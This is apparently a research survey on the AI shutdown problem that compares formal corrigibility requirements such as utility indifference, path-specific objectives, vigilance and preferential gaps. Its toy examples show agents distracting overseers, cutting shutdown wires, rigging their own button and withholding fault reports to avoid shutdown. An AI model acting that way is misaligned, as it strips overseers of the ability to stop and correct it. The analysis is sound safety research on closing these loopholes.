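Premise 2 would be false if the overseer could not observe the agent's behavior at all. The requirement would then hold, but the button would give no protection against bad behavior. If the agent can choose whether to do its harmful work openly or in secret, that choice changes the chance that the button is pressed, and the requirement fails again.

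Premise 3 is false for a machine with very few options. A thermostat can't do much to alarm anyone, so even an attentive overseer would treat all its actions alike. A developer could try to make the same true of a more capable agent by removing every alarming action, but if that worked, the developer would have little need for a shutdown button.

### Influence through good behavior

A defender of the requirement may reply that it was never meant to forbid every kind of influence. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, distinguishes avoiding early shutdown by manipulating the user, which counts as resisting shutdown, from avoiding it by satisfying the user, which does not. This distinction seems right, but accepting it means conceding that equal probabilities are the wrong test. Thornley also notes that the distinction makes an aversion to resistance harder to train,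 because whether an action counts as resistance then depends partly on what humans prefer.

The three-step model doesn't contain enough information to draw the distinction. In their first theorem, Soares and colleagues describe a manipulative action as one that lowers both the value of normal operation and the chance of a press, but they add that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Suppose the agent's extra care over a subagent, which reassures the programmers, reduces the value of normal operation from 10 to 9 and the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. Distracting the programmers changes both quantities by the same amounts, so any rule based only on these two quantities must treat both actions alike. Yet in the first case the programmers don't press because they have correctly concluded that the subagent is safe, and in the second because they aren't paying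 attention. A definition that separates the cases needs to refer to the overseer's vigilance, the agent's incentives or the path by which an action affects the signal.

Requiring the agent to keep the chance of a press the same as under a chosen default action doesn't help. Suppose the default is slightly careless work, which the overseer stops 10% of the time, and careful work would reduce this to 2%. An agent required to keep the chance at 10% could work carefully only if it also did something alarming now and then.

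Thornley's earlier paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, avoids these cases by restricting the situations it covers. In a "shutdown-influencing state", the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens once the button is or isn't pressed. Here a requirement can apply to the choice itself, which should be to leave the button alone. But the careful agent isn't in such a state, because its care also changes how the subagent behaves later. Most ordinary work also falls outside these states, because it affects the world as well as the overseer's opinion of the agent.

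Another approach is to let the agent influence the signal but remove its interest in doing so. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, meaning the time until shutdown. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It therefore acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. This need not be true, since the overseer may still press the button because of something the agent does.

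Utility indifference also removes the agent's interest in how likely a button press is, since by Theorem 5 the agent acts as if no press were coming. But the agent can still take extra steps to change that likelihood.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that will see the result of a coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. The agent can simply watch, or it can build a tiny mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin comes up tails. In their version, nobody else presses the button. Adding an overseer who presses with probability q, independently of the coin, shows how the example bears on forecast invariance:

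```
press = overseer;        // 1 with probability q
if (a1 == arm && coin == tails) press = 1;
```

If the agent watches, the button is pressed with probability q, independently of the coin, so the average value of U_N given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin comes up heads and the overseer doesn't press. This has probability (1 − q)/2, so the chance of a press is (1 + q)/2. Since the coin must have come up heads if there was no press, the average given no press is now 10.

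A utility-indifferent agent ranks its first actions by exactly these averages, so it builds the arm:

| q | Chance of a press if it watches | Chance of a press with the arm | Value of watching | Value of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 5 | 10 |

The values are the same for every q below 1, and at 1 the correction is undefined. Comparing different values of q is also fair, because for each action the coin has the same distribution given no press. The agent therefore satisfies forecast invariance perfectly, even though its choice raises the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.55 in the first row.

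Self-composition separates the two requirements in the same way. If the tester gives the copies different forecasts and lets each choose, both build the arm, so the assertion that they act alike holds. The tester can instead make one copy watch and the other build the arm. If the coin then lands tails and the overseer does not press the button in either run, the button goes down only in the run with the arm. The probability that the coin lands tails and the overseer does not press is (1 − q)/2, which is how much the arm adds to the chance of a press.

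Neither requirement implies the other, because strict non-influence can also hold without forecast invariance. In the construction example, neither action affected the chance of a press, so strict non-influence held, but the ordinary expected-utility maximizer violated forecast invariance.

If shutdown counts as worth nothing, the arm doesn't raise the agent's average U_N. With q = 0.1, watching yields 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the arm yields 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, because the arm only replaces worthless runs with shutdowns. The agent prefers the arm because the correction term makes a press worth as much as the average run without one, and the arm has removed all the bad runs from that average. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which values an action by what it indicates about the world.

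The same reasoning can lead the agent to take reckless gambles. Suppose it can choose between a certain 9 and a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays nothing. If the agent has an arm that presses the button whenever the ticket loses, it values the ticket at 10, so it gives up the certain 9. If q is 0.1, the chance of a press is then 99.91%.

The agent can also have a reason to prevent a press. If an existing arm presses the button on heads, the button goes unpressed only on tails, and removing the arm raises the value from 0 to 5. Soares and colleagues warn that humans could have the same effect as this arm. If the agent realized that humans would shut it down after an event it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change that tendency.

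They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, and causal indifference does solve this example. When the agent supposes that someone imposes "no press" from outside, the coin still comes up tails half the time, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. If the two actions are also equally good under U_S, the agent will prefer watching if building the arm causes even a small loss of utility.

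### Whether an agent may cause its own shutdown

An agent that builds the arm violates the third desideratum, the ban on causing a press. Researchers disagree about whether to keep this ban. Soares and colleagues keep it because an agent that wants a press but can't reach the button might do harm to provoke one. In the coin example, a version of this danger arises without a badly chosen shutdown reward. An agent without access to its button might commit in advance to destructive acts whenever something goes worse than it hoped, so that the programmers shut it down in exactly those cases.

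Thornley also keeps the ban, partly because agents that seek shutdown are unlikely to do much useful work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes such an agent from earlier research. Its reward is zero in the shutdown state and negative in every other state, so its best policy is to go to the shutdown state. The agent doesn't resist shutdown, but it has no reason to do anything else first.

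How much the ban forbids depends on what "cause" means. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) keeps the ban in a model where a variable records whether the agent shuts down. The agent can block shutdown by setting the variable to 0 or cause it by setting the variable to 1. In this sense, an agent that reports a dangerous fault in itself and leaves the decision to the overseer has not caused a shutdown. Soares and colleagues' wording is broader, and its ban on causing a press in any other way could include such a report.

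Thorstad drops the ban on influencing the signal because in some cases continuing would lead to catastrophe. He also defines the shutdown problem in terms of particular circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different behavior. He notes that a request to stop is evidence of danger. An agent that receives such a request before deciding what to do about the button may therefore press it itself. The ban would count this as a failure, even though the agent did what the human asked.

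Other researchers want agents to seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this avoids some dangerous intermediate goals and provides a tripwire for dangerous capabilities, and that they can answer the objection that such an AI would manipulate humans into pressing the button. Conitzer develops a similar idea in which the AI is contained by two nested sandboxes, or restricted environments, with the shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the AI escape it and reach the button, while the outer one is as strong as possible. An AI that can't escape the inner sandbox pursues a secondary goal of being helpful.

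This design is meant to make a harmless route to shutdown easier than a harmful one. For example, the inner sandbox could open when the AI solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, provided these puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person. Conitzer does not claim that this is sure to work. The AI might create other powerful systems to ensure that it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to favor its plan. People might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the AI, until the safeguard no longer worked.

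The reasons for the ban are harmful provocation and lost work, and a developer could try to forbid those directly. Thorstad's version still requires the agent to pursue its goals competently, which would exclude an agent that shut itself down at once. But an agent with the arm can still count as competent under U_N, because it scores 4.5 on average with or without the arm. A developer who dropped the ban would therefore have to account separately for the harm from needless shutdowns, which could be large. Conitzer describes people who come to depend on a powerful AI that one day finds a way to switch itself off, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes the related point that Benavoli and colleagues' solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the shutdown.

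## Weaker requirements on influence over the signal

Strict non-influence rules out both an agent that reassures its overseer by working carefully and one that distracts the overseer. A useful requirement must allow the first and rule out the second. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by comparing the agent's conduct with a standard, examining its reasons for acting, assessing the quality of the overseer's judgment, or prohibiting some conduct outright.

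### No more influence than a baseline

The simplest relaxation compares the agent with a chosen baseline policy. Let ā be the action the baseline would take in the agent's situation. The agent may take an action a only if a press remains at least as likely as it would be under the baseline:

p(Press ; a) ≥ p(Press ; ā).

To check this, a tester lets the agent choose its first action in one copy of the system, imposes ā in the other, and compares how often the overseer sends the signal. Suppose the baseline is to leave the programmers alone. An agent that distracts them fails, because it lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. An agent that leaves them alone passes, although it failed strict non-influence. (A developer who also wants to forbid provocation can add an upper limit.)

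The requirement still misclassifies careful work if the baseline is slightly careless, because the overseer stops the careful agent less often than it would stop the baseline agent.

Choosing a better baseline is difficult. Consider an agent that runs a factory's cooling system. If the baseline is doing nothing, the idle cooling system would alarm the overseer, who would press the button 90% of the time. An agent that does its job and gets stopped 5% of the time would then count as having prevented a press. The developer could instead set the baseline to whatever a U_N maximizer would do. But if falsifying the temperature readings raises U_N, the baseline would include falsified readings, and the agent would be allowed to falsify them too. Honest and competent work would be the right baseline, but a developer who could specify that for every situation would have little need for the requirement.

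The developer also has to decide when the comparison starts. Suppose the agent cut the signal wire yesterday. If the baseline is to do nothing from now on, the signal cannot arrive today under the baseline either, so the agent may leave the wire cut. If the comparison starts from the day the agent was switched on, the wire would still be intact under the baseline, so the agent has to repair it. That seems right, but the same rule also applies to harmless changes. If the agent mended a pump last week, and the pump's failure would have made the overseer press the button today, the agent now has to give the overseer some other reason to press it.

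### No incentive to control the signal

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask whether an agent has anything to gain by influencing a variable. They represent its situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other relevant variables, and arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a system recommends posts to a user and tries to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also through the user's opinions. The designers want the system to suit the user's interests, but not to polarize the user to make the clicks more predictable. The designers worry about the influence that runs from posts through opinions to clicks.

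In a shutdown problem, the decision is the agent's first action, and the signal takes the place of the opinions. Let Signal(a) be the signal that would have followed if the agent had taken the action a. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over the signal if, for every optimal policy, some action a gives

E[U, with the signal replaced by Signal(a)] ≠ E[U].

The left side combines two runs. The first supplies the signal that follows from a. In the second, the agent takes its own best action, but the signal from the first run replaces the one that would have followed. If this replacement changes the expected utility, the agent's effect on the signal affects how well it does. Self-composition normally keeps the two copies separate, but here one copy has to pass a value to the other.

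Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice of numbers for a diagram produces such an incentive if and only if the diagram contains a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility. They also define a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy reacts to changes in some variable. Forecast invariance rules out responses to the chance of shutdown, while a ban on control incentives concerns the agent's effect on the signal.

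The definition rightly rejects the utility-indifferent agent that builds an arm to press its own button when a coin lands tails. *Human Control* reports an earlier finding that indifference methods remove the control incentive over the shutdown instruction. That holds if the agent treats the signal as imposed from outside. But the correction that Soares and colleagues use averages over the cases in which nobody presses, and the arm changes which cases those are. Suppose the overseer presses 10% of the time regardless of the coin. With the arm, the agent expects a utility of 10 whether or not a press follows. Now let it build the arm, but replace its signal with the one that would have come if it had only watched. The 10% of cases with a press are still worth 10. In the other 90%, the button stays up even when the coin lands tails, so these cases average 5. The total drops to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9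 × 5 = 5.5, which means that the agent does have a control incentive. (This calculation applies the published definition to the coin example and is not a published result.)

### Ignoring effects that pass through the signal

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this analysis into an objective for training. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate action there can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs, which it may be unethical to rank at all. An overseer's decision to press a button also seems to fit. The agent gets credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part:

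1. Choose a default action.
2. Predict the signal that would follow from the default action, for each way that chance events could turn out.
3. Value every available action by the utility it would produce with that signal in place of its own.
4. Take the action with the highest expected value.

In the example with the programmers, the default could be to leave them alone, which leads to a press half the time. If a proper shutdown is worth c, leaving them alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c. Distracting or provoking them is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × c, because the calculation ignores their effect on the chance of a press. Leaving them alone is better for every c, so the agent needs no correction term. The agent also loses its incentive to build the arm, because if the default is to watch the coin, building the arm changes neither the coin nor the signal used in the calculation.

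A default action does less harm here than a baseline does, because it only determines which signal the agent assumes. The agent is neither rewarded nor penalized for reassuring the overseer through careful work, so it can still work carefully for other reasons. A bad default can still distort the agent's plans. If the default action would lead the overseer to press the button almost every time, the agent plans as if it were about to shut down and gives little weight to normal operation.

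*Human Control* describes causal indifference as a special case of this method. Causal indifference gives the two signal values fixed weights, while the four steps above use the chance of a press under the default action. In the construction example, where neither action affects that chance, an agent that follows the four steps writes the shutdown code once the chance exceeds 1/101, just as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer does. It therefore violates forecast invariance but has no incentive to control the signal. For the robot that people switch off at 2 a.m., this combination looks desirable. The robot can put down its load at 1:55 because shutdown is coming, yet it gains nothing from persuading anyone to change the schedule. (This too follows from the definitions and is not a published result.)

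The method fails when an agent damages the signal for unrelated reasons. Suppose it can cut the signal wire and sell the copper for 0.1. The calculation assumes that the signal arrives as it would have with an intact wire, so selling the copper looks like a pure gain of 0.1. The agent therefore cuts the wire, and its overseer can no longer stop it.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may systematically affect the delicate part of the world as a side effect. They therefore also require that part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. For example, making users type "delete my repository" before a deletion prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, and their method suits systems with that kind of protection. A wire made of valuable copper lacks it, because an agent might take the wire for the metal. They regard proving stability as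 an open problem. The second step also requires a good causal model, because experiments alone cannot reveal path-specific effects beyond a single time step.

### Learning what the overseer wants

An agent could also treat the signal as evidence about a fact it cannot change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) considers agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Such an agent may steer its learning toward a reward that is easy to earn, much as a child who wants permission might ask the more lenient parent.

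The paper defines two properties that limit this. A learning process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over everything it might learn, is the same whichever policy it follows. A process is uninfluenceable if it consists of learning facts about the environment that the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. Both definitions compare all the policies the agent could follow. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable.

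The agents from the eight-line program illustrate the gap. Suppose an agent learns whether it ought to stop by looking at the signal, and the overseer initially wishes to stop it half the time. The persuader lowers the average share of "stop" verdicts from one half to zero, so a process that allows persuasion is riggable. The contrarian makes the overseer do the opposite of what they first wished, which reverses every verdict but keeps the average at one half. If reversal were the only interference available, the process would be unriggable even though the agent could reverse every instruction. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns of this kind of inversion. Riggable processes are even more dangerous, because an agent may accept a guaranteed loss on every possible reward function to push its learning in one direction.

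Unriggability, if applied to the signal itself, would again require every action to leave the chance of a press the same. Uninfluenceable learning is more permissive because it lets the agent affect the signal, as long as the agent cannot affect the underlying fact that the signal is evidence for. If that fact is the overseer's original wish, b, the agent cannot change it by talking the overseer out of pressing, and would only lose its best evidence about b. An agent that wants to act on b therefore has a reason not to interfere with the overseer's decision.

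That reason disappears if the agent believes it can decode a distorted answer. In an example from *Human Control*, an operator prefers one of the options 0, 1 and 2, each with equal probability, and the agent must choose the matching option. If the agent first manipulates the operator, the operator reports the next option up, or 0 in place of 2. Nothing the agent does changes the operator's preference, so the agent's learning fits the definition of uninfluenceable. Manipulation also slightly raises the agent's expected utility, so it manipulates the operator and corrects the answer. But if the agent is wrong and the operator reports accurately even when manipulated, the agent changes a right answer to a wrong one, and the expected utility is −2/3. An agent that leaves the operator alone and follows the report gets 2/3 with either kind of operator.

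Designers who want an uninfluenceable process also have to define a great deal in advance. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that if the process is "asking a parent", someone has to define both "asking" and "parent". For shutdown, someone would have to define what the overseer wished before the agent had any effect on them. A watchful overseer may have no such fixed wish, because what they want depends on how the agent behaves. The agent would then have to learn a full rule for how the overseer would respond to each thing it might do.

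### Keeping the overseer vigilant

*Human Control* allows the agent to influence the request as long as the human is vigilant, meaning that they still request shutdown whenever they should, given what they know when deciding. A vigilant human may also request shutdown at other times, so a human who always requests it is vigilant even if they know nothing.

An agent is shutdown instructable if it obeys an imposed request, keeps the human vigilant and is cautious, which are the three properties in the guarantee for causal indifference. The definition separates the careful agent from the distracting one, even when both lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. The careful agent's programmers don't press because continuing is better on the evidence they have. The distracted programmers sometimes fail to press when, given their evidence, they should.

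*Human Control* proves that every instructable agent has non-negative expected utility for the human. When shutdown is better than continuing, the vigilant human asks for it and the agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The human's expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, which caution ensures is at least 0.

By the theorem described earlier, obedience and vigilance are together equivalent to non-obstruction: no vigilance-preserving change in the human leaves them worse off than with shutdown. The proof that vigilance is necessary relies on changing only the human's values. Suppose that in some cases the human should ask for shutdown but doesn't. If their values change so that letting the agent continue in those cases is disastrous, but their behavior stays the same, they still don't ask and are worse off than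 if they had shut the agent down. Caution is not part of the equivalence, because an agent that has made itself indispensable also does better than shutdown.

An agent might instead stop whenever it should because it has worked out the human's values. *Human Control* calls this shutdown alignment and shows that it often still requires the agent to follow instructions. A shutdown-aligned agent must keep the human vigilant and obey the shutdown requests that actually occur if it meets four conditions: it is cautious, it can reliably shut itself down, it does not always shut down, and it stays uncertain enough about the human's values that shutdown might be right whenever the human has requested it or has stopped being vigilant.

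Instructability allows other manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human lets it continue because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

*Human Control* argues that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information, but this seems too strong. Suppose the agent has a fault 10% of the time. Continuing is worth −10 to the human with the fault and 10 without it, and shutdown is worth 0. If the agent reports every fault, the human shuts it down in those cases and gets 9 on average. If it never reports one, the human knows only the odds, and continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average. That is more than 0, so a vigilant human never asks for shutdown. The silent agent is also obedient and cautious, so it meets the whole definition even though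 it avoids every shutdown that an honest report would have caused. The guarantee of a non-negative result still holds, but the human gets 8 instead of the 9 that honest reports would have given. This example applies the paper's definitions and is not a published result.

A more basic difficulty is that vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. *Human Control* offers an algorithm that maximizes any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, and the proof that it works is immediate. But *Human Control* also notes that a developer who had the true utility function could simply build an agent to maximize it. People want shutdown buttons largely because they might have got that function wrong.

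The paper suggests substitutes that need less knowledge. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could detect lies. To make the system cautious, designers could have it favor actions with small or reversible effects. According to the paper, existing methods will probably fall short in some cases, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1. Obedience avoids the problem of values, though someone still has to define what counts as shutting down.

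### Paying nothing to change the length of a run

Thornley looks for a condition on the agent's preferences that developers could train it to satisfy without first specifying everything humans value. *The Shutdown Problem* begins with three theorems about why ordinary preferences cause trouble.

The First Theorem is the result already described: an agent with a preference between being shut down and carrying on will reliably prevent or cause a press. Besides not caring whether it has tampered with the button, the agent must meet five conditions:

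- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between prospects to which it is indifferent.

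Such an agent can leave the button alone, prevent a press or cause one. For it, each option is a gamble between being shut down and continuing to run, so it chooses the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

An agent with no preference between the two would escape this result, but the Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one. The difficulty is clearest if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent prefers delivering ten parcels to delivering nine, and is indifferent between delivering nine and being shut down now. It must then prefer delivering ten to being shut down, so it has a reason to prevent a press whenever it expects to deliver ten. Its indifference depends on the same narrow balance that a fixed shutdown reward had to strike.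 By the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will also accept losses early on to prevent or cause a later press, and a more patient agent will accept larger ones.

Thornley's solution is to drop completeness, so that an agent can lack a preference between two outcomes without being indifferent. He calls this a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a gap can persist when one outcome improves slightly. A person torn between careers in law and music would probably still be torn if the law firm offered one more dollar a year, whereas someone exactly indifferent would take the law job. If an agent has such a gap between shorter and longer runs, an extra parcel in the longer run does not make it prefer that run.

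The resulting requirement is that the agent not sacrifice value to shift probability between shorter and longer runs. The agent must reject an action if another is at least as good for every run length and better for some length. In the example with the programmers, a press ends the run early, and the run is worth c whether or not the agent distracts them. Without a press, the run lasts longer and is worth 10 if the agent leaves them alone and 9 if it distracts them. Distraction is therefore no better in the short run and worse in the long one, so the agent rejects it, however much it would lower the chance of a press. But if distraction did not reduce the value of the long run, this requirement would not exclude it. And if cutting the wire brought a small gain in runs of every length, the agent would have to reject leaving the wire intact.

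The requirement can also discourage sensible precautions. Suppose a rover can spend an hour on maintenance to make a breakdown less likely, and a breakdown counts as the end of its run. The rover would skip the maintenance, because doing so gets more work done in a run of any given length.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail for nonpayment, you would be better off having kept the money. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. An agent without preferences between run lengths similarly ignores that its actions can give it more time to do good. Thorstad adds that the loss has no upper limit, since a longer run could always offer more. A defender could reply that ignoring the chance of more time is the safeguard, because an agent that will make sacrifices for more time to deliver parcels will also make sacrifices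 to delay its shutdown. For the rover, the developer could define run length by the shutdown signal alone, so that breakdowns don't count. Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown dangerously without the safeguard.

Thorstad objects to the First Theorem on the grounds that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. He therefore adds to Thornley's model a stage in which a human may request shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button.

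This answers the theorem as it applies to the button, but the request now has the role the button had. The agent can also act before the request comes, and a dog with only these two preferences has a reason to eat where it can't hear the request. Under Thorstad's own definition of the shutdown problem, the agent must not prevent requests, so he needs agents that respect wishes people have not yet expressed. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect advanced agents to lack such respect even when a catastrophe is at stake. Thornley thinks that reliably giving agents the right goals could remain difficult, and wants a safeguard that works without such respect.

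### Forbidding interference

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) gives the agent a duty not to interfere with a press of the shutdown button and a duty to comply with a press. These duties take absolute priority. The agent first compares actions by how far it expects them to violate its duties, and considers their value only to break ties, so the proposal doesn't need to balance shutdown against normal operation. The agent may prefer that nobody press the button, but no gain in utility could justify distracting the programmers to prevent a press.

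The prohibition also applies whatever the agent's reason for interfering. An agent that cuts the wire to sell the copper violates it just as much as one that cuts the wire to stay on, so the prohibition covers the case that path-specific objectives fail to handle.

Absolute duties have a well-known problem with risk. If the duty forbids only actions that are certain to interfere with the button, it allows an action with a 99% chance of jamming it. If it forbids any risk of interference, the agent can hardly do anything, because almost every action carries some tiny risk. Barrington's solution is to round the expected violation. Suppose jamming the button counts as a violation of 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. An action with a 4% chance of jamming the button has an expected violation of 0.04, which rounds to 0, so the agent may take it if it is useful enough. But after 25 such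 actions with independent risks, the chance that at least one has jammed the button is about 64%. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent accumulates risk.

The word "interfere" is harder to define. It could cover careful work that reassures the overseer, or a report that leaves out an awkward detail. Deciding whether it does requires a baseline, a test of vigilance or some other way of separating good influence from bad. Barrington acknowledges that the agent will be motivated to look for loopholes because it still prefers to keep running. The developer has to specify the duties precisely and then succeed in training the agent to adopt them.

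Thornley doubts that training an aversion to button manipulation can provide real assurance, because the concept seems complex and developers cannot yet predict or explain their systems' behavior well enough to know that the aversion is sufficiently general and strong. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

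### The same runs from different motives

Some of these requirements concern what an agent does, and others concern why it does it. An agent can meet one kind without meeting the other. For example, two agents might work beside a signal wire and never touch it. The first has nothing to gain from cutting the wire. The second would gain from cutting it, but a camera covers the wire, and a guard would shut the agent down at once if it tried. As long as the camera stays on, the two agents have the same runs, so no hyperproperty can distinguish them, just as none could distinguish the defiant persuader from the ordinary one.

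Two agents can also do equal harm with different motives. One cuts the wire that carries its shutdown signal for the copper, and the other cuts its wire to avoid shutdown. Only the second has a control incentive over the signal, but neither agent's overseer can stop it.

A developer who fears what will happen when the camera breaks has a reason to care about the agent's motive, but that motive is hard to find out. Farquhar and colleagues define motive through incentives, so their analysis applies to agents of any internal design. But incentives depend on the objective the agent actually maximizes, and an agent trained on a path-specific objective may have learned to pursue a different one. In that case, the diagram does not describe the agent the developer has. *Human Control* notes that a direct formal version of corrigibility would probably need a definition of intent, which the paper's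 own behavioral definition avoids.

A tester can narrow the gap by enlarging the set of runs. The tester can make the camera an input, switch it on in one copy and off in the other, let each agent see whether it is on, and require both copies to leave the wire alone. The first agent passes and the second fails. But this exposes only motives that depend on something the tester thought to vary, so an agent deterred by a hidden microphone would still pass.

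### Whether indifference is necessary or sufficient

Many of these alternatives respond to doubts about indifference. *Human Control* quotes an informal definition of corrigibility from Soares and colleagues that requires more than their five formal desiderata. Under this definition, a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. When it changes itself or builds new systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

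Critics object that indifference to the shutdown button is necessary for all this but not sufficient. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to repair a broken one, or to tell the overseer something that might lead to a press. It might also manipulate people into helping with its ordinary task, which would leave them less able to judge whether to stop it.

Holtman, whose simulated agent lobbied over the production of petrol cars, claims less for indifference than these critics expect of it. He uses "corrigible" for an agent that provably meets six mathematical properties, five of them taken from Soares and colleagues. His proofs hold only under stated conditions, such as a non-hostile environment. He presents the result as a safety layer that lowers the risk without eliminating it, and he considers it utopian to demand proof of perfect safety in every circumstance.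 His critics reply that readers will take "corrigible" in the ordinary sense, and that a proof about a clearly defined button doesn't show how an advanced agent would identify the button in its own model of the world. The agent might not distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

Indifference to shutdown may also be unnecessary. Barrington's agent wants the button to stay unpressed but leaves it alone because of a duty. An agent with a path-specific objective can value normal operation at 10 and shutdown at 3 and still, by its own calculation, gain nothing from distracting the programmers.

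## Agents and overseers that behave randomly

Most real agents and overseers are partly unpredictable. A language model usually samples its words at random, and an overseer may or may not be watching at the right moment. This gives "no influence" and "same behavior" more than one meaning, because two systems can have equal chances of an outcome and still produce different outcomes on a given occasion.

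### A coin that hides the agent's influence

Suppose an agent can run on either of two machines, numbered 0 and 1. The overseer tosses a fair coin to decide which machine to inspect, and presses the shutdown button if the agent isn't there:

```
coin = toss();           // 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2
press = 0;
if (coin != a1) press = 1;
```

The button goes down when exactly one of `coin` and `a1` equals 1:

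| Coin | Press if a1 = 0 | Press if a1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |

The probability of a press is 1/2 for either action, so strict non-influence holds. Now double the program, give both copies the same coin, set `a1` to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and assert that `press` ends up equal. The assertion fails whichever way the coin lands. On every single occasion, the agent's choice of machine determines whether the overseer stops it. (This toy example combines the earlier definitions and is not a published result.)

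The comparison is meaningful only if both copies use the same coin flip. With separate flips, `press` would differ half the time even if both copies took the same action.

How much this influence matters depends on what the agent can see. If the agent chooses before the coin toss, it can't use the influence to avoid shutdown. If it sees the coin first, it can move to the machine that the overseer is about to inspect, and the overseer will never stop it. A tester who compares only "always 0" with "always 1" misses this, because both policies give the same probability of a press. Comparing every policy the agent could follow, including policies that look at the coin, shows that the chance of a press can be anything from 0 to 1.

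Requiring equal outcomes under the same chance events is usually too strict, because almost any action can change individual outcomes without changing their probabilities. For example, an agent that takes a second longer to reply might delay the overseer's lunch, causing the overseer to miss a colleague who would have mentioned a fault.

A developer can instead hold fixed only the facts that ought to determine the signal. If b is the overseer's original wish, the requirement becomes

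p(Press | b; a) = p(Press | b; a′) for all a, a′ and b.

The contrarian agent, which reverses the overseer's original wish, fails this because it lowers the chance of a press from 1 to 0 when b = 1.

### What experiments can reveal

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) studies how to find out whether a website uses a visitor's data when the investigator can't read the site's code. It explains the difficulty with an experiment in which a scientist gives a drug to some mice. In a simple model, each mouse is one of four types: it lives either way, dies either way, dies only if treated, or lives only if treated. The scientist can't tell which type a mouse is, because they see only one of its two possible outcomes.

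Occasions for pressing a button fall into the same four types. On half the occasions in the coin example, the overseer presses only if `a1` is 1, and on the other half only if `a1` is 0. A second overseer ignores the agent and presses whenever a coin lands heads, so half the occasions lead to a press whatever the agent does, and the other half never do. Both overseers press half the time after either action. A tester who can't see the coin therefore can't tell them apart with any number of trials, even though only the first overseer's decisions depend on what the agent does.

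The uncertainty is often smaller than this. If two actions lead to a press with probabilities p and q, the choice between them affects whether a press occurs on at least |p − q| of occasions, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. For the coin, these limits are 0 and 1. In the earlier example where careful work lowered the chance of a press from 10% to 2%, they are 8% and 12%.

To find the exact share, the tester needs a causal model of how the action and the chance events jointly produce the signal. Tschantz and colleagues use structural equations, each of which sets one variable as a function of others. They define X as having an effect on Y, with Z held at z, if setting X from outside to two different values gives Y two different probability distributions.

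They prove that this notion of effect matches probabilistic noninterference, a standard security requirement that any two sequences of inputs with the same public part give the same distribution of public outputs. A system violates this requirement if and only if, for some fixed sequence of public inputs, the secret inputs have an effect on the public outputs. If we treat the agent's action as the secret input and the signal as the public output, strict non-influence means that the action has no causal effect on the signal.

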